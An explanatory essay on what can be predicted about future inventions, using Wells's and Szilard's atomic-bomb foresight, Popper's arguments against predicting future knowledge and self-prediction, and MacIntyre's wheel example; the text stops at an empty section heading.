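# Philosophical and empirical limits on predicting the content of future inventions

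## What can be predicted about an invention before it exists

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques will become available, when, and how well they will work. Governments and companies use it to decide which research to fund and which surprises to prepare for. Unlike rainfall, an invention is partly a piece of knowledge, so anyone who could describe a future invention in full would seem to have invented it already. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know.

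Yet some forecasts about things that nobody has yet invented come true. How much they can contain depends on what exactly they predict. The atomic bomb is a useful example. A novelist described one three decades before it existed, and a physicist worked out part of its principle five years before anyone knew what it would be made of.

### Wells's bomb and Szilard's chain reaction

By the early twentieth century physicists knew that uranium and radium give off energy as their atoms break down, but they didn't know how to speed up the process. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagines a future in which someone finds a way. Early in the novel a professor tells his audience that a bottle of about fourteen ounces of uranium contains at least as much energy as they would get from burning 160 tons of coal. "We cannot pick that lock at present," he says of releasing this energy quickly,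 but he adds that "we will". In the story a chemist succeeds in 1933, atomic engines enter industry in 1953, and airmen drop atomic bombs on Paris and Berlin in a war in 1956.

The bomb is a black sphere two feet across, made of an artificial element that Wells invented and named Carolinum. The bomb-thrower bites open a celluloid stud to let air reach a chemical coating, which sets off radioactive decay that starts in the sphere's outer layer and works inward. Carolinum releases half its energy in seventeen days and half of the remainder in the next seventeen, so the bomb melts into the ground and erupts like a small volcano for weeks, months or years.

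The bombs of 1945 worked quite differently. Neutrons (uncharged particles found in the atomic nucleus) split nuclei of uranium or plutonium, each split released more neutrons, and the reaction ended in about a millionth of a second. Wells had predicted the function, a weapon that uses atomic energy and lets one aeroplane wreck a city, but almost nothing of the mechanism. He could hardly have predicted the mechanism, since physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932.

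The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard read the novel that year and took it for fiction. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in a speech that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Istvan Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was waiting at a traffic light near Russell Square in London when he thought of a way to get that power. (Szilard's two accounts differ slightly in detail, as the BBC's *A Point of View* points out, but agree in substance.) He imagined an element that splits when a neutron hits it and emits two neutrons. Those two would split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, the four would release eight, and so on. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A large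 enough lump of such an element would release its energy on an industrial scale, or explode.

Szilard did not know whether such an element existed. According to the Nuclear Museum, even with his insight, physicists could not say which elements would sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, but beryllium turned out not to work. His 1934 patent application describes a chain between beryllium and carbon, and it relies on heavier relatives of the neutron that nobody had observed. The reaction he needed was the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938.

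### Four kinds of prediction

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for the US defence and intelligence agencies, adapts an older definition in which a technology forecast may concern a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of spread. People often don't distinguish between these when they ask whether someone "predicted" an invention. The Wells case is easier to judge if four of them are considered separately.

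An *arrival prediction* is a forecast that some method meeting a stated need will exist by a certain date, without saying what the method is. One example is "By 1956 people will have a way to release atomic energy quickly", which came true more than a decade early. The professor makes the same kind of prediction in his lecture when he says that someone will pick the lock but that he does not know how.

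A *timing prediction* specifies when an invention will exist. It can be a single date, or a curve that gives, for every future year, the probability that some method will exist by then. The curve is a set of arrival predictions, one for each year, and it can never fall over time. Some of Wells's dates are close to the real ones, but little of this is skill. His chemist succeeds in the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and his bombs come eleven years after the real ones. In a 1921 preface, Wells explained that he had put the war off partly to give the chemist time to finish, and he remarked that "1956—or for that matter 2056" might be none too late for the discovery. He would have accepted dates a century apart, so he did not predict much about timing.

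A *performance prediction* is a forecast of how well the best available technology will do on some measure by a given date, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft or the cost of a unit of computing. Wells also made one, describing an atomic car engine that runs thirty-seven miles for a penny and adds nine and a quarter pounds to the weight of the vehicle. Nobody has built anything like it. A forecaster can therefore be right that a source of energy will arrive and badly wrong about what it will do. Conversely, someone who extends a trend in aircraft speeds may get the speed right without having thought of the jet engine.

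A *content prediction* is a forecast that identifies an invention's method in enough detail to distinguish it from its rivals. Carolinum fails this test completely. Szilard's idea is harder to place. It was detailed enough to distinguish a chain reaction from the hastened decay Wells had imagined, and Szilard could work out a good deal from it, including the need for a minimum mass. But it did not specify whether the device would use uranium or beryllium, and anyone who tried to build the device from his patent would have failed. Whether he "predicted the content" of the atomic bomb therefore depends on which rivals the prediction has to rule out. Because content comes in degrees, anyone claiming that an invention was foreseen, or could not have been, should specify how much detail they mean. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that a forecast generally becomes less secure as it becomes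 more detailed.

The novel shows that a person can get an invention's function right and its mechanism wrong, but not how often forecasters get either right. Readers remember it because its atomic bombs came true, and Wells himself wrote in 1921 that its misses far outnumbered its hits.

### "Some method" and "which method"

Part of the difference between arrival and content is a matter of plain probability. Write S for "some method meets the need by the date" and A for "method A meets the need by the date". Whenever A is true, S is true as well. S therefore covers every case that A covers, and possibly others:

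P(S) = P(A) + P(S and not A) ≥ P(A)

The last term of the sum is the chance that A fails and something else works. It cannot be negative, so "some method works" is always at least as probable as "method A works". The two probabilities are equal only if there is no chance that another method works when A fails.

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose people want a cheap way to store summer electricity until winter, and a forecaster is asked about the next twenty years. She knows of four candidate methods and gives each a 10% chance of being the first to meet the need within that time. She gives another 30% to the *catch-all*, the possibility "something not on this list". Only one method can be first, so the five possibilities exclude one another and she can add them up:

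10% + 10% + 10% + 10% + 30% = 70%

She puts the chance that some method will meet the need in time at 70%, but gives no named method more than 10%. The other 30% is the chance that nothing works in time. Even if she knew that a method would arrive, the probability of each named candidate would rise only to one in seven (10/70, about 14%), and the catch-all would stand at three in seven. She can therefore be fairly confident that a method will arrive without being confident about which one, and there is no inconsistency in this.

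The catch-all is the largest single entry, but it doesn't predict the invention's content, because it names no method. If she had left it out and added up only the methods she could name, she would have put the probability of arrival at 40%. A physicist in 1914 who listed the ways to release atomic energy would have been in a similar position, because the list could not have included the method that eventually worked. It is harder to say how anyone could justify giving the catch-all 30% rather than 3%.

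Adding the probabilities to get 70% is valid only if the possibilities exclude one another. If the forecaster asks instead whether each method will work at all, several may succeed. In Wells's story, four makes of atomic engine reach the market within a couple of years, one of them "differing widely in principle" from the others. If the five figures stay the same and the methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9⁴ × 0.7), or about 54%. If the methods tend to succeed or fail together, the chance is lower still, but never below 30%, the probability of the most likely entry. In all of these cases, arrival is at least as probable as any one method, though the size of the gap varies.

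Performance predictions share some of this advantage. The prediction that the best battery will store at least a certain amount of energy per kilogram is true if any battery stores that much, so it is at least as probable as the same prediction about one particular design.

The rule also applies to predictions that something will never happen. The claim that no method will work covers every method, including those nobody has thought of, so it can be no more probable than the claim that one particular method will fail. Rutherford said that physicists were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. He may have had good reasons to doubt each technique he knew of, but his statement also covered the neutron chain reaction, which he had not considered and which Szilard thought of within weeks.

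None of this makes an invention likely to arrive. People have wanted a perpetual motion machine for centuries, and "some design will work" is at least as probable as "this design will work", but both probabilities are practically zero because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine. Wells's professor had physical evidence, since radium was known to contain the energy and to release it slowly. That evidence supports a forecast that someone might learn to speed up the release, but falls well short of proving it.

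### Undiscovered, unpublished and public

Whether an invention lies in the future also depends on whose knowledge one means. It may be undiscovered, known only to a few people who have not published it, or public, even if a working product still requires years of engineering.

The idea of the neutron chain reaction passed through all of these. Before 1933, so far as anyone can tell, it was undiscovered. For the next few years a small circle knew of it. Szilard discussed it with several physicists and the chemist Chaim Weizmann, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Patent Office did not publish the patent until 1949, by which time chain reactions had been public knowledge for a decade. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was splitting uranium atoms in 1934 without recognising it. Since nobody knew, fission counts as undiscovered until the end of 1938.

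A method counts as future knowledge, in the sense that concerns philosophers such as Popper, only if nobody has discovered it yet. A commentator who announced in 1936 that someone would soon conceive of a neutron chain reaction would have been describing an idea already recorded in a sealed file. He might have inferred it from gossip, orders for beryllium or a talkative physicist's sudden silence. An undiscovered method leaves no such traces. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a method is undiscovered or secret, so their catch-all category for unknown methods has to cover both.

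Inventions that are already public can also cause surprise. The National Research Council notes that in many cases a technology proves disruptive because few or no experts expected it to mature when it did, or because they misjudged its effects. If the technology was already public, the experts failed to predict its timing or performance, which has no bearing on whether anyone can foresee an idea that no one has yet had.

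### Paradigms and AI timelines

These distinctions also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where a *paradigm* is a basic way of building and training systems. One example is large language models, which learn to predict text. Another is reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good results. An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability.

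If that level requires a paradigm that nobody has discovered, a forecaster cannot say what the paradigm will be. She can still estimate how likely it is to arrive by each date, but the timeline's value then depends on whether she has evidence for those estimates.

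## Popper's arguments that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper argued against a kind of political theory he called *historicism*, which holds that history follows laws or patterns that can be used to predict its future course. In Marx's theory, a leading example, feudalism has to give way to capitalism, capitalism to socialism, and socialism to communism. Popper replied that history depends on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict what they will learn.

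Popper defended this reply with a short five-step argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) and with a technical proof about whether machines can predict themselves. He published the proof in a pair of papers in 1950 and reworked it in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1982.

### The five-step argument

In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

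1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that does for history what theoretical physics does for the planets.
5. Therefore historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

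McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the inference to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births, and his prediction failed. The case shows that later discoveries can make a forecast wrong, but not that they always will.

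The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Popper thought social science could not predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will happen. Astronomers get an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, by combining a law with the information that its conditions hold. Popper held that this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system nearly fits that description, unlike a society that keeps learning new things. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change, and this warning applies to anyone who forecasts technology by extending a curve.

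Popper immediately limited his conclusion. He accepted that economists can predict what will follow under stated conditions, and said his argument counts against historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. McDonough gives the example of an economist who knows the state of the American economy in January 2016 and the exact details of a tax cut, and who predicts growth for the next twelve months. The example may overstate economists' ability to predict growth, but new discoveries will usually make little difference within a year.

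The concession is less help to someone forecasting inventions. An economist can hope that no discovery upsets her forecast, but someone forecasting an invention is predicting the discovery itself. If step 2 is true without qualification, it applies to every such forecast.

### Is the key premise true by definition?

Popper called step 2 "convincing in itself" and supported it with one sentence, which his readers quote in two versions. McDonough's version is that if human knowledge grows, then "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, has "anticipate today" instead of "know today". The choice of verb greatly changes what the sentence implies.

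If the sentence uses "know", it is true but nearly trivial. Let K₀ be everything people know today and K₁ everything they will know tomorrow. The new knowledge, N, is whatever is in K₁ but not in K₀, so by definition nothing in N is in K₀. This holds whether tomorrow brings a thousand discoveries or none, in which case N is empty.

Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. Peter Urbach challenged Popper's whole case in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives a particularly clear version of the objection that the key premise is true by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the right answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is a truism and does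 not show whether the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, Popper's premise does not show that there will be any unforeseen knowledge.

The objection is correct about the sentence, but it does less damage to the argument as a whole. Popper wrote "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", so he was assuming growth rather than trying to prove it. The assumption is also safe. Mises Wire accepts that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated and that more are likely. But Popper can no longer claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", because his conclusion also depends on the expectation, drawn from experience, that people will keep making discoveries and that these will keep changing history.

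Eerik Lagerspetz, who reconstructed the argument in 2004 and defended it against some of its critics, concluded that it is itself based on a weak form of historicism. A possible reason is that anyone who uses the argument to show that history is unpredictable has to predict that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering, which is a general forecast about the course of history. In the terms used for Wells's novel, this forecast resembles an arrival prediction. Popper therefore cannot rule out every forecast about future knowledge, because his own argument depends on one.

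With "anticipate", the sentence is no longer a truism, and its truth depends on how much a person has to anticipate. In naimisha_forest's example, someone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have had much of the invention. But people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set, as Mises Wire points out. They anticipated its function but not its mechanism. Popper's premise is false if "anticipate" covers forecasts like theirs, but much more plausible if it covers only complete predictions of an invention's content. Alasdair MacIntyre's example of predicting the wheel also supports this narrower version.

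Even a complete description is not yet knowledge. Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, a Polish study of Popper's case against determinism, explains that Popper used "the growth of knowledge" to mean the acceptance of theories that people now reject or have never heard of, not the appearance of new ideas, some of which turn out to be old. Szilard had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know whether any element would sustain one. A person can therefore write down a future theory today as a guess, but she cannot yet have the evidence that will first persuade people to accept it.

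Suppose physicists are 90% sure that next year's experiments will make them 99% sure of a certain theory. If their probabilities are consistent, they must already be at least 89% sure of the theory (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891). They cannot confidently expect good evidence to convince them while remaining unconvinced now. This version of Popper's premise allows for uncertainty and is not a truism about the word "future", but it applies only to theories that somebody has already stated.

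### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Step 3 raises a separate difficulty, because people might be able to predict important things about the future even if nobody can predict new knowledge. Mises Wire observes that Popper could be right that the whole course of history is unpredictable while Marxists are right that capitalism will fall. Similarly, a chess grandmaster playing a beginner can't list the moves in advance, because she doesn't know what the beginner will do, but she can be nearly certain that she will win.

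A follower of Popper would presumably answer that some unforeseen discovery might rescue capitalism. That possibility is a good reason to be less confident in the Marxist forecast, but how much less confident depends on how likely such a discovery is and how much difference it would make. The five steps contain no information about either.

The difficulty extends beyond Marxism. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, writes as a philosopher who thinks claims to scientific knowledge have to pass predictive tests. Anyone who holds that standard has a reason to care about step 2. Where scientific innovation changes how people live and nobody can foresee it, social scientists will struggle to make the successful predictions their theories need. The limit is tighter in some fields than in others. A forecast of how people will make electricity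 in fifty years depends heavily on new science, which matters very little to a forecast of next year's school enrolment.

### The proof that a machine cannot predict itself

Popper admitted that finding a premise convincing does not amount to proving it. He said he had given a logical proof elsewhere, but that it was complicated and formal enough for many people to doubt its significance. The proof concerns *self-prediction*, a predictor's forecast of its own future states, including its future predictions.

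One of Popper's arguments begins with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one moment. If the world is deterministic, so that its present state and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, such an intelligence could calculate the entire future. Popper thought that nobody could test a claim about a being with unlimited information and perfectly exact measurements. Baczyński describes how Popper replaced this being with a "predictor", a machine that is part of the physical world, obeys its laws and measures with finite accuracy.

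This gave Popper a more precise doctrine to attack, which he called "scientific" determinism. It holds that any event can in principle be predicted from within the world, to any chosen degree of accuracy. A single event that no machine inside the world can predict would therefore refute it.

Popper looked for that event in the machine's own future. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A working predictor affects its surroundings. It uses power, gives off heat and produces results that people may act on.
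2. To predict its surroundings as accurately as anyone might ask, it therefore has to predict its own effects on them.
3. Those effects depend on its later states, which include the results of calculations it has not yet done.
4. It therefore has to predict those results before it reaches them.
5. It cannot do this completely. By the time it has worked out what its results will be, it has already reached them, and the answer comes too late to count as a prediction.

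Popper compared the machine to a man drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. If the plan has to show everything in the room, it has to show itself. Each new line changes the room, so he has to draw the line again on the smaller plan within the plan, which changes the room again. As Baczyński tells it, the finished drawing can never include the movement the man's hand is making at that moment.

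Calculating faster than events unfold would not generally let a machine predict its own future completely. Suppose a machine calculates its future at twice the speed of events, so that after one hour it holds a complete description of its state at hour two. At hour two it will hold a complete description of its state at hour four. That description is part of its state at hour two, so the machine must already hold it at hour one. By the same reasoning, it must also hold descriptions of its states at hour eight, hour sixteen and so on without end. After one hour the machine would have to store its whole future. A machine with finite memory cannot do that unless its future is simple enough to compress, for example because it repeats.

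The proof applies to people as well as machines. A scientist who cannot predict what she will know tomorrow cannot fully predict what she will do, and so cannot fully predict what will happen in her laboratory.

Popper's book also makes a separate argument against Laplace, which is easy to confuse with the one about self-prediction. In many systems a tiny initial difference grows into an enormous one, so a forecaster may be unable to say how precisely she must measure the present to reach a given accuracy. The biologist John Maynard Smith connects this point with the mathematics of chaos in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. Chaos would limit a forecaster even if she never had to predict herself. Maynard Smith lists the self-prediction argument among Popper's other reasons and calls it reasonable.

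### How strong the proof is

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's 1950 papers and think that none of them quite succeeds, as Popper himself seems to have admitted. Two of the arguments rely on the predicting machine's limited capacity, since it cannot describe its own act of describing or store enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers agree that a real machine has these limits, but ask whether a machine without them would still fail to predict a system it is part of.

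The remaining argument uses the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine today whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that the machine cannot answer the later question, and Popper inferred that it cannot answer today's question either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a machine that prints an error message instead of answering mathematical questions. Anyone could predict the error message, so the example does not produce an unpredictable physical event.

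Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, gives the Gödel argument much more weight, treating it as the foundation of Popper's case. This disagreement matters little for inventions, because predicting how the next battery will work doesn't require a machine to establish its own consistency. The relevant part of the proof is the timing, because an invention results from a long process of thought and experiment, and people who try to predict it in full are carrying out part of that process.

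### Why more machines do not help

If a machine cannot predict itself, a faster machine might be able to predict it by finishing the same calculation first. An exact copy would be useless, because two identical machines that start at the same time with the same data reach each result at the same moment.

The second machine can predict the first only while the first remains unaffected by it. Takács explains Popper's point that once the first machine gets information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The second machine then has to predict its own actions to predict the first machine's, which is the original problem. In practice the two form a single larger machine. Popper wrote that the predictor would need a "one-way membrane" that lets information in but no influence out, and Rummens and Cuypers add that no such membrane can physically exist.

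If the influence is too small to matter, however, the second machine can predict the first. A third machine could then predict the second, and a fourth could predict the third, but in a world with finitely many machines, the last machine's results remain unpredicted.

Popper extended the result from machines to societies of scientists who exchange findings. The history of the neutron chain reaction helps show why. Suppose a colleague had predicted in August 1933 exactly what Szilard would think of in September. The colleague would have had to think of the chain reaction himself in August. If he had told other physicists, they would have dated the discovery to August and credited him with it. If he had kept quiet, he would have predicted Szilard's idea, but nobody would have predicted that he would have it first. In either case, physicists as a group would have made the discovery a month earlier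 without having foreseen it.

This is more informative than the truism about tomorrow's knowledge because it shows what happens when someone tries to get round that truism. Anyone who predicts an idea in full and with good grounds has the idea earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. Colleagues might still make useful forecasts about each other. In August 1933, a physicist could have said that Szilard was likely to have some idea about atomic energy before long, without having such an idea herself.

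### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers construct a case in which a predictor inside a fully deterministic universe fails even with perfect measurements and unlimited calculating power. Takács presents the case in a form adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and exactly one of them will light at noon. At 11:59 the predictor must record its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button. A sensor detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb. The prediction is therefore wrong even though the predictor has complete information about how the box works.

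In symbols, let P be the prediction and A the outcome, each of them either 0 (red) or 1 (blue). The predictor's task is to make P = A. The wiring makes A = not-P. Putting these together gives

P = not-P

which has no solution. Suppose the predictor follows a rule of pressing red whenever it cannot find an answer. Everyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can then work out that the blue bulb will light. But the predictor still can't record that answer, because if it pressed blue, the red bulb would light.

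The case doesn't depend on free will or chance, since a simple circuit is enough. A faster predictor has the same problem, because it must still give its prediction a minute before noon.

An observer outside the universe would have no trouble. Let U₀ be the complete state of the universe at the start. Because the universe is deterministic, U₀ fixes both the insider's prediction and the outcome:

P = g(U₀)
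A = h(U₀)

The outsider must make a prediction, P*, that equals A. It works out A from the second equation and sets P* to match, so the three equations in three unknowns (P, A and P*) always have a solution. The insider must make P = A, but the first two equations already fix both P and A, which leaves three equations for only two unknowns. The insider may happen to be right, but determinism does not guarantee it. The two cases differ because the insider's prediction is itself an event in the universe, and the outsider's is not.

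Many predictions from within succeed all the same. Astronomers' calculations have some minute gravitational effect on Jupiter, but they can safely ignore it when they predict the planet's position. And even when a prediction does affect the outcome, it can still come true. If the outcome depends on the prediction by some rule f, a correct prediction is any solution of

P = f(P)

Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a "fatalist" who always does what he hears predicted, so every prediction about him comes true. They regard solvable cases like this as exceptions, which seems too pessimistic. If the possible outcomes are 0 and 1, the subject can follow only four rules: always produce 0, always produce 1, follow the prediction, or oppose it. All but the last allow a correct prediction. With n possible outcomes, the share of rules that allow no correct prediction is ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, which is 25%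 for two outcomes and rises towards about 37% as n grows. Counting rules does not show how often people or machines follow each one, and a predictor may miss a correct answer that exists. Still, a prediction does not have to fail just because it influences its subject.

Some human affairs do resemble the box with the bulbs. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn which features of capitalism were supposed to cause a revolution, and change them. Inventions are usually different, because predictions don't affect facts such as whether a material conducts electricity without resistance. A forecast may still change who finds a method and when, by drawing researchers and money towards it or away from it, but it cannot make a workable method unworkable.

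### The dispute over the outside predictor

Takács reports an objection by Victor Gijsbers, who denies that being outside the universe explains the outsider's success. If the outsider calculates its answer step by step, and a machine inside the universe can run the same calculation, that machine can find out the outsider's answer and do the opposite.

Gijsbers bases this on Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that applies the decider to its own code, then runs for ever if the output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs for ever". The decider would be wrong about this program whichever output it gave.

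Rummens and Cuypers had already considered a machine that tries to defy the outsider's prediction. They define the outsider as always right, so the machine would have to bring about the opposite of what it brings about (A = not-A), which is impossible. Gijsbers argues that an outsider who has to calculate, using methods that the inhabitants can copy, may not meet that definition, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.

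Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the impossibility of self-prediction underlies the whole paradox. In her example, a man has a computer that calculates his next decision from a complete record of his brain. Reading the answer changes his brain, so the prediction now rests on an outdated record. This is a good reason to think the prediction might fail, but it does not show that it must. Rummens and Cuypers mention someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed. If he sees no reason not to help, he may well do as predicted.

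*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects the larger conclusions and holds that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. This is easier to accept if "predictable" means that the outcome follows from the starting state and the laws, as it does with the bulbs, than if it means that someone in the world can announce the outcome correctly. The second meaning is the one that matters to a forecaster.

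### The scope of the arguments

The arguments exclude different things, and none of them excludes forecasting as such.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The five steps | Having today the knowledge that people will first gain later | Guesses, conditional predictions, and forecasts that something new will turn up |
| The self-prediction proof | A machine or society that predicts all its own future results, in full, before it reaches them | Partial forecasts of its own future, and forecasts of things it hardly affects |
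| The paradox of predictability | A correct public prediction of something that always does the opposite | Secret predictions, and predictions of things that ignore or follow them |

Popper's arguments do not rule out assigning probabilities to future inventions, because each argument concerns knowledge, complete prediction or a definite answer. A forecaster who gives four candidate methods a 10% chance each does not claim to know which one will work, and she need not calculate her own future thoughts. The physicist David Deutsch holds that such probabilities are ruled out too, but that claim needs a separate argument, which Popper's proof does not provide.

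Popper's proof does not rule out predicting when a result will arrive, because such a prediction need not contain any information about the result. Suppose a computer has to find the smallest factor, other than 1, of a twelve-digit number by trying each possible divisor in turn. If the number is not prime, this factor is less than a million, so the computer needs fewer than a million trials. At a thousand trials a second, it will finish in under seventeen minutes. Its programmer can be certain of this before it starts, without knowing the factor. If she has the computer print the deadline first, it is in a sense forecasting its own future knowledge.

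Researchers rarely have such a guarantee. The programmer knows that the answer is on a finite list and how long it takes to check the list. A researcher looking for a cheap way to store summer electricity until winter knows neither, and has to estimate from weaker evidence when she will find one. Her forecast is less secure than the programmer's, but for reasons unrelated to self-prediction.

A better-informed outsider can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery. A teacher who sets her class a well-chosen puzzle may know which theorem the pupils will find by Friday, and roughly how they will prove it, because she already knows the theorem and doesn't tell them before they find it. No human forecaster has such prior knowledge of a discovery that will be new to everyone.

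## Whether an invention can be described before anyone has its concepts

Popper's arguments concern what people can know. In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued for a more basic limit. He held that some inventions are unpredictable because forecasters lack the concepts they would need to say what they are predicting. If he is right, they cannot even guess what such an invention will be.

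### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre credits the example to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one of them predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes it, struggling to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody can be going to invent the wheel, because "I have just invented it". Set out in steps, the argument is:

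1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. If the invention consists essentially of a radically new concept, she cannot say what it is without working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is making the invention.
4. So once she has made the prediction, the invention is no longer in the future.

MacIntyre's political target was managers and social scientists who claimed that they could predict and control human behaviour, and Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces his decades of opposition to them. *After Virtue* lists radical conceptual innovation as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, according to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*. The others are choices people have not yet made, their attempts to outwit one another, and accident. To answer the managers and social scientists, MacIntyre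 had to show that experts could never remove all the unpredictability. He neither needed nor offered a rule for telling which inventions are predictable.

MacIntyre's argument does not cover every case that Popper's does. Suppose physicists have measured a particle's mass to five digits and will measure the sixth next year. They cannot know the sixth digit today, so Popper's premise applies. But they already have every concept they need to list the ten possible digits and give each a probability of 10%, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply. Szilard was in a similar position once he had thought of the chain reaction.

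Where MacIntyre's argument applies, it is more restrictive than Popper's. A forecaster without the concept of a wheel cannot list "wheel" as a candidate and give it even a 1% probability, so her forecast can cover it only under the catch-all.

MacIntyre also imagines a program that uses the state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians to identify unproved formulas that someone will prove within ten years. He says the program would need a general procedure for separating provable formulas from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic, so MacIntyre concludes that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as "a truth of logic".

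This argument goes too far. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every formula, but MacIntyre's program has to be right about only some. It could search for proofs and print each formula it proves, although it would then be making the discoveries itself. It could also estimate, from how long similar problems took to solve, that a conjecture has a 30% chance of being proved within ten years. Church's theorem does not apply to such estimates. The argument also does not involve missing concepts, since people can already write down any of the formulas in question.

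### Was the wheel radically new?

The main argument depends heavily on the word "radically". MacIntyre considers the objection that Jules Verne, and the Icarus myth's author long before him, predicted human flight. He replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so a flying machine is a new concept but not a radically new one. His examples of radical novelty include quantum mechanics, special relativity and Greek tragedy.

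By this standard, the wheel is a doubtful case. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the hard part was connecting a stable platform to a rolling cylinder, rather than thinking of the cylinder. People first managed this around 3500 BC, when they were already casting alloys and building sailing boats. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* points out that the basic mechanism of rotation existed long before vehicles had wheels and axles. A whorl is a weight with a hole in the middle that spinners fit to a rod to keep it turning. Someone who knew both the whorl and the sledge had at least some of the parts of a cart, just as Verne had the bird and the machine. MacIntyre's speakers may have lived too early to know the whorl, in which case the wheel would be a radical invention for them but an additive one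 for their descendants.

It is also possible that nobody had to think of the wheel all at once. Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, propose that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains reached it by small improvements, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. The miners would have started with loose logs under a loaded container. Each log drops out behind as the container passes over it, and carrying it back to the front is awkward in a narrow tunnel. Sockets under the container would keep the logs in place, and the miners could smooth and grease the sockets to reduce friction. Grooves worn or cut into the logs would hold the grease, and wider grooves would let the cart clear stones on the ground. Eventually the grooves would merge into one long, thin middle section with a thick disc at each end, turning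 the log into an axle with two wheels.

Each step makes the cart easier to use. Alacoque and colleagues calculate the force P needed to push it as

P = mgμr / √(1 + μ²(1 − r²))

where m is the mass of the cart without its wheels, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ measures the friction in the socket, and r is the axle's radius divided by the wheel's. For a plain log, r is 1. With a cart of 100 kilograms and an illustrative μ of 0.3, the miner has to push as hard as he would to hold up 30 kilograms. Thinning the axle to a tenth of the wheel's radius reduces this to about 2.9 kilograms.

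Alacoque and colleagues then gave an algorithm a plain roller and had it gradually change the shape to reduce the pushing force. It produced a wheel and axle. This suggests that a description of what a device must do, together with the physics, can be enough to find the device. But Alacoque and colleagues made the test easier by starting with the known answer and looking for a starting shape, a goal and a set of constraints that would lead to it. The formula also separates the radius at the socket from the radius at the ground, and anyone who could have written that down in the Stone Age would already have been close to inventing the wheel. The researchers acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians.

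If this account is roughly right, though, the concept of the wheel may have come after the wheel itself. For centuries, miners could have correctly predicted that the next year's carts would be easier to push without anyone predicting the wheel.

### Rescher on future questions

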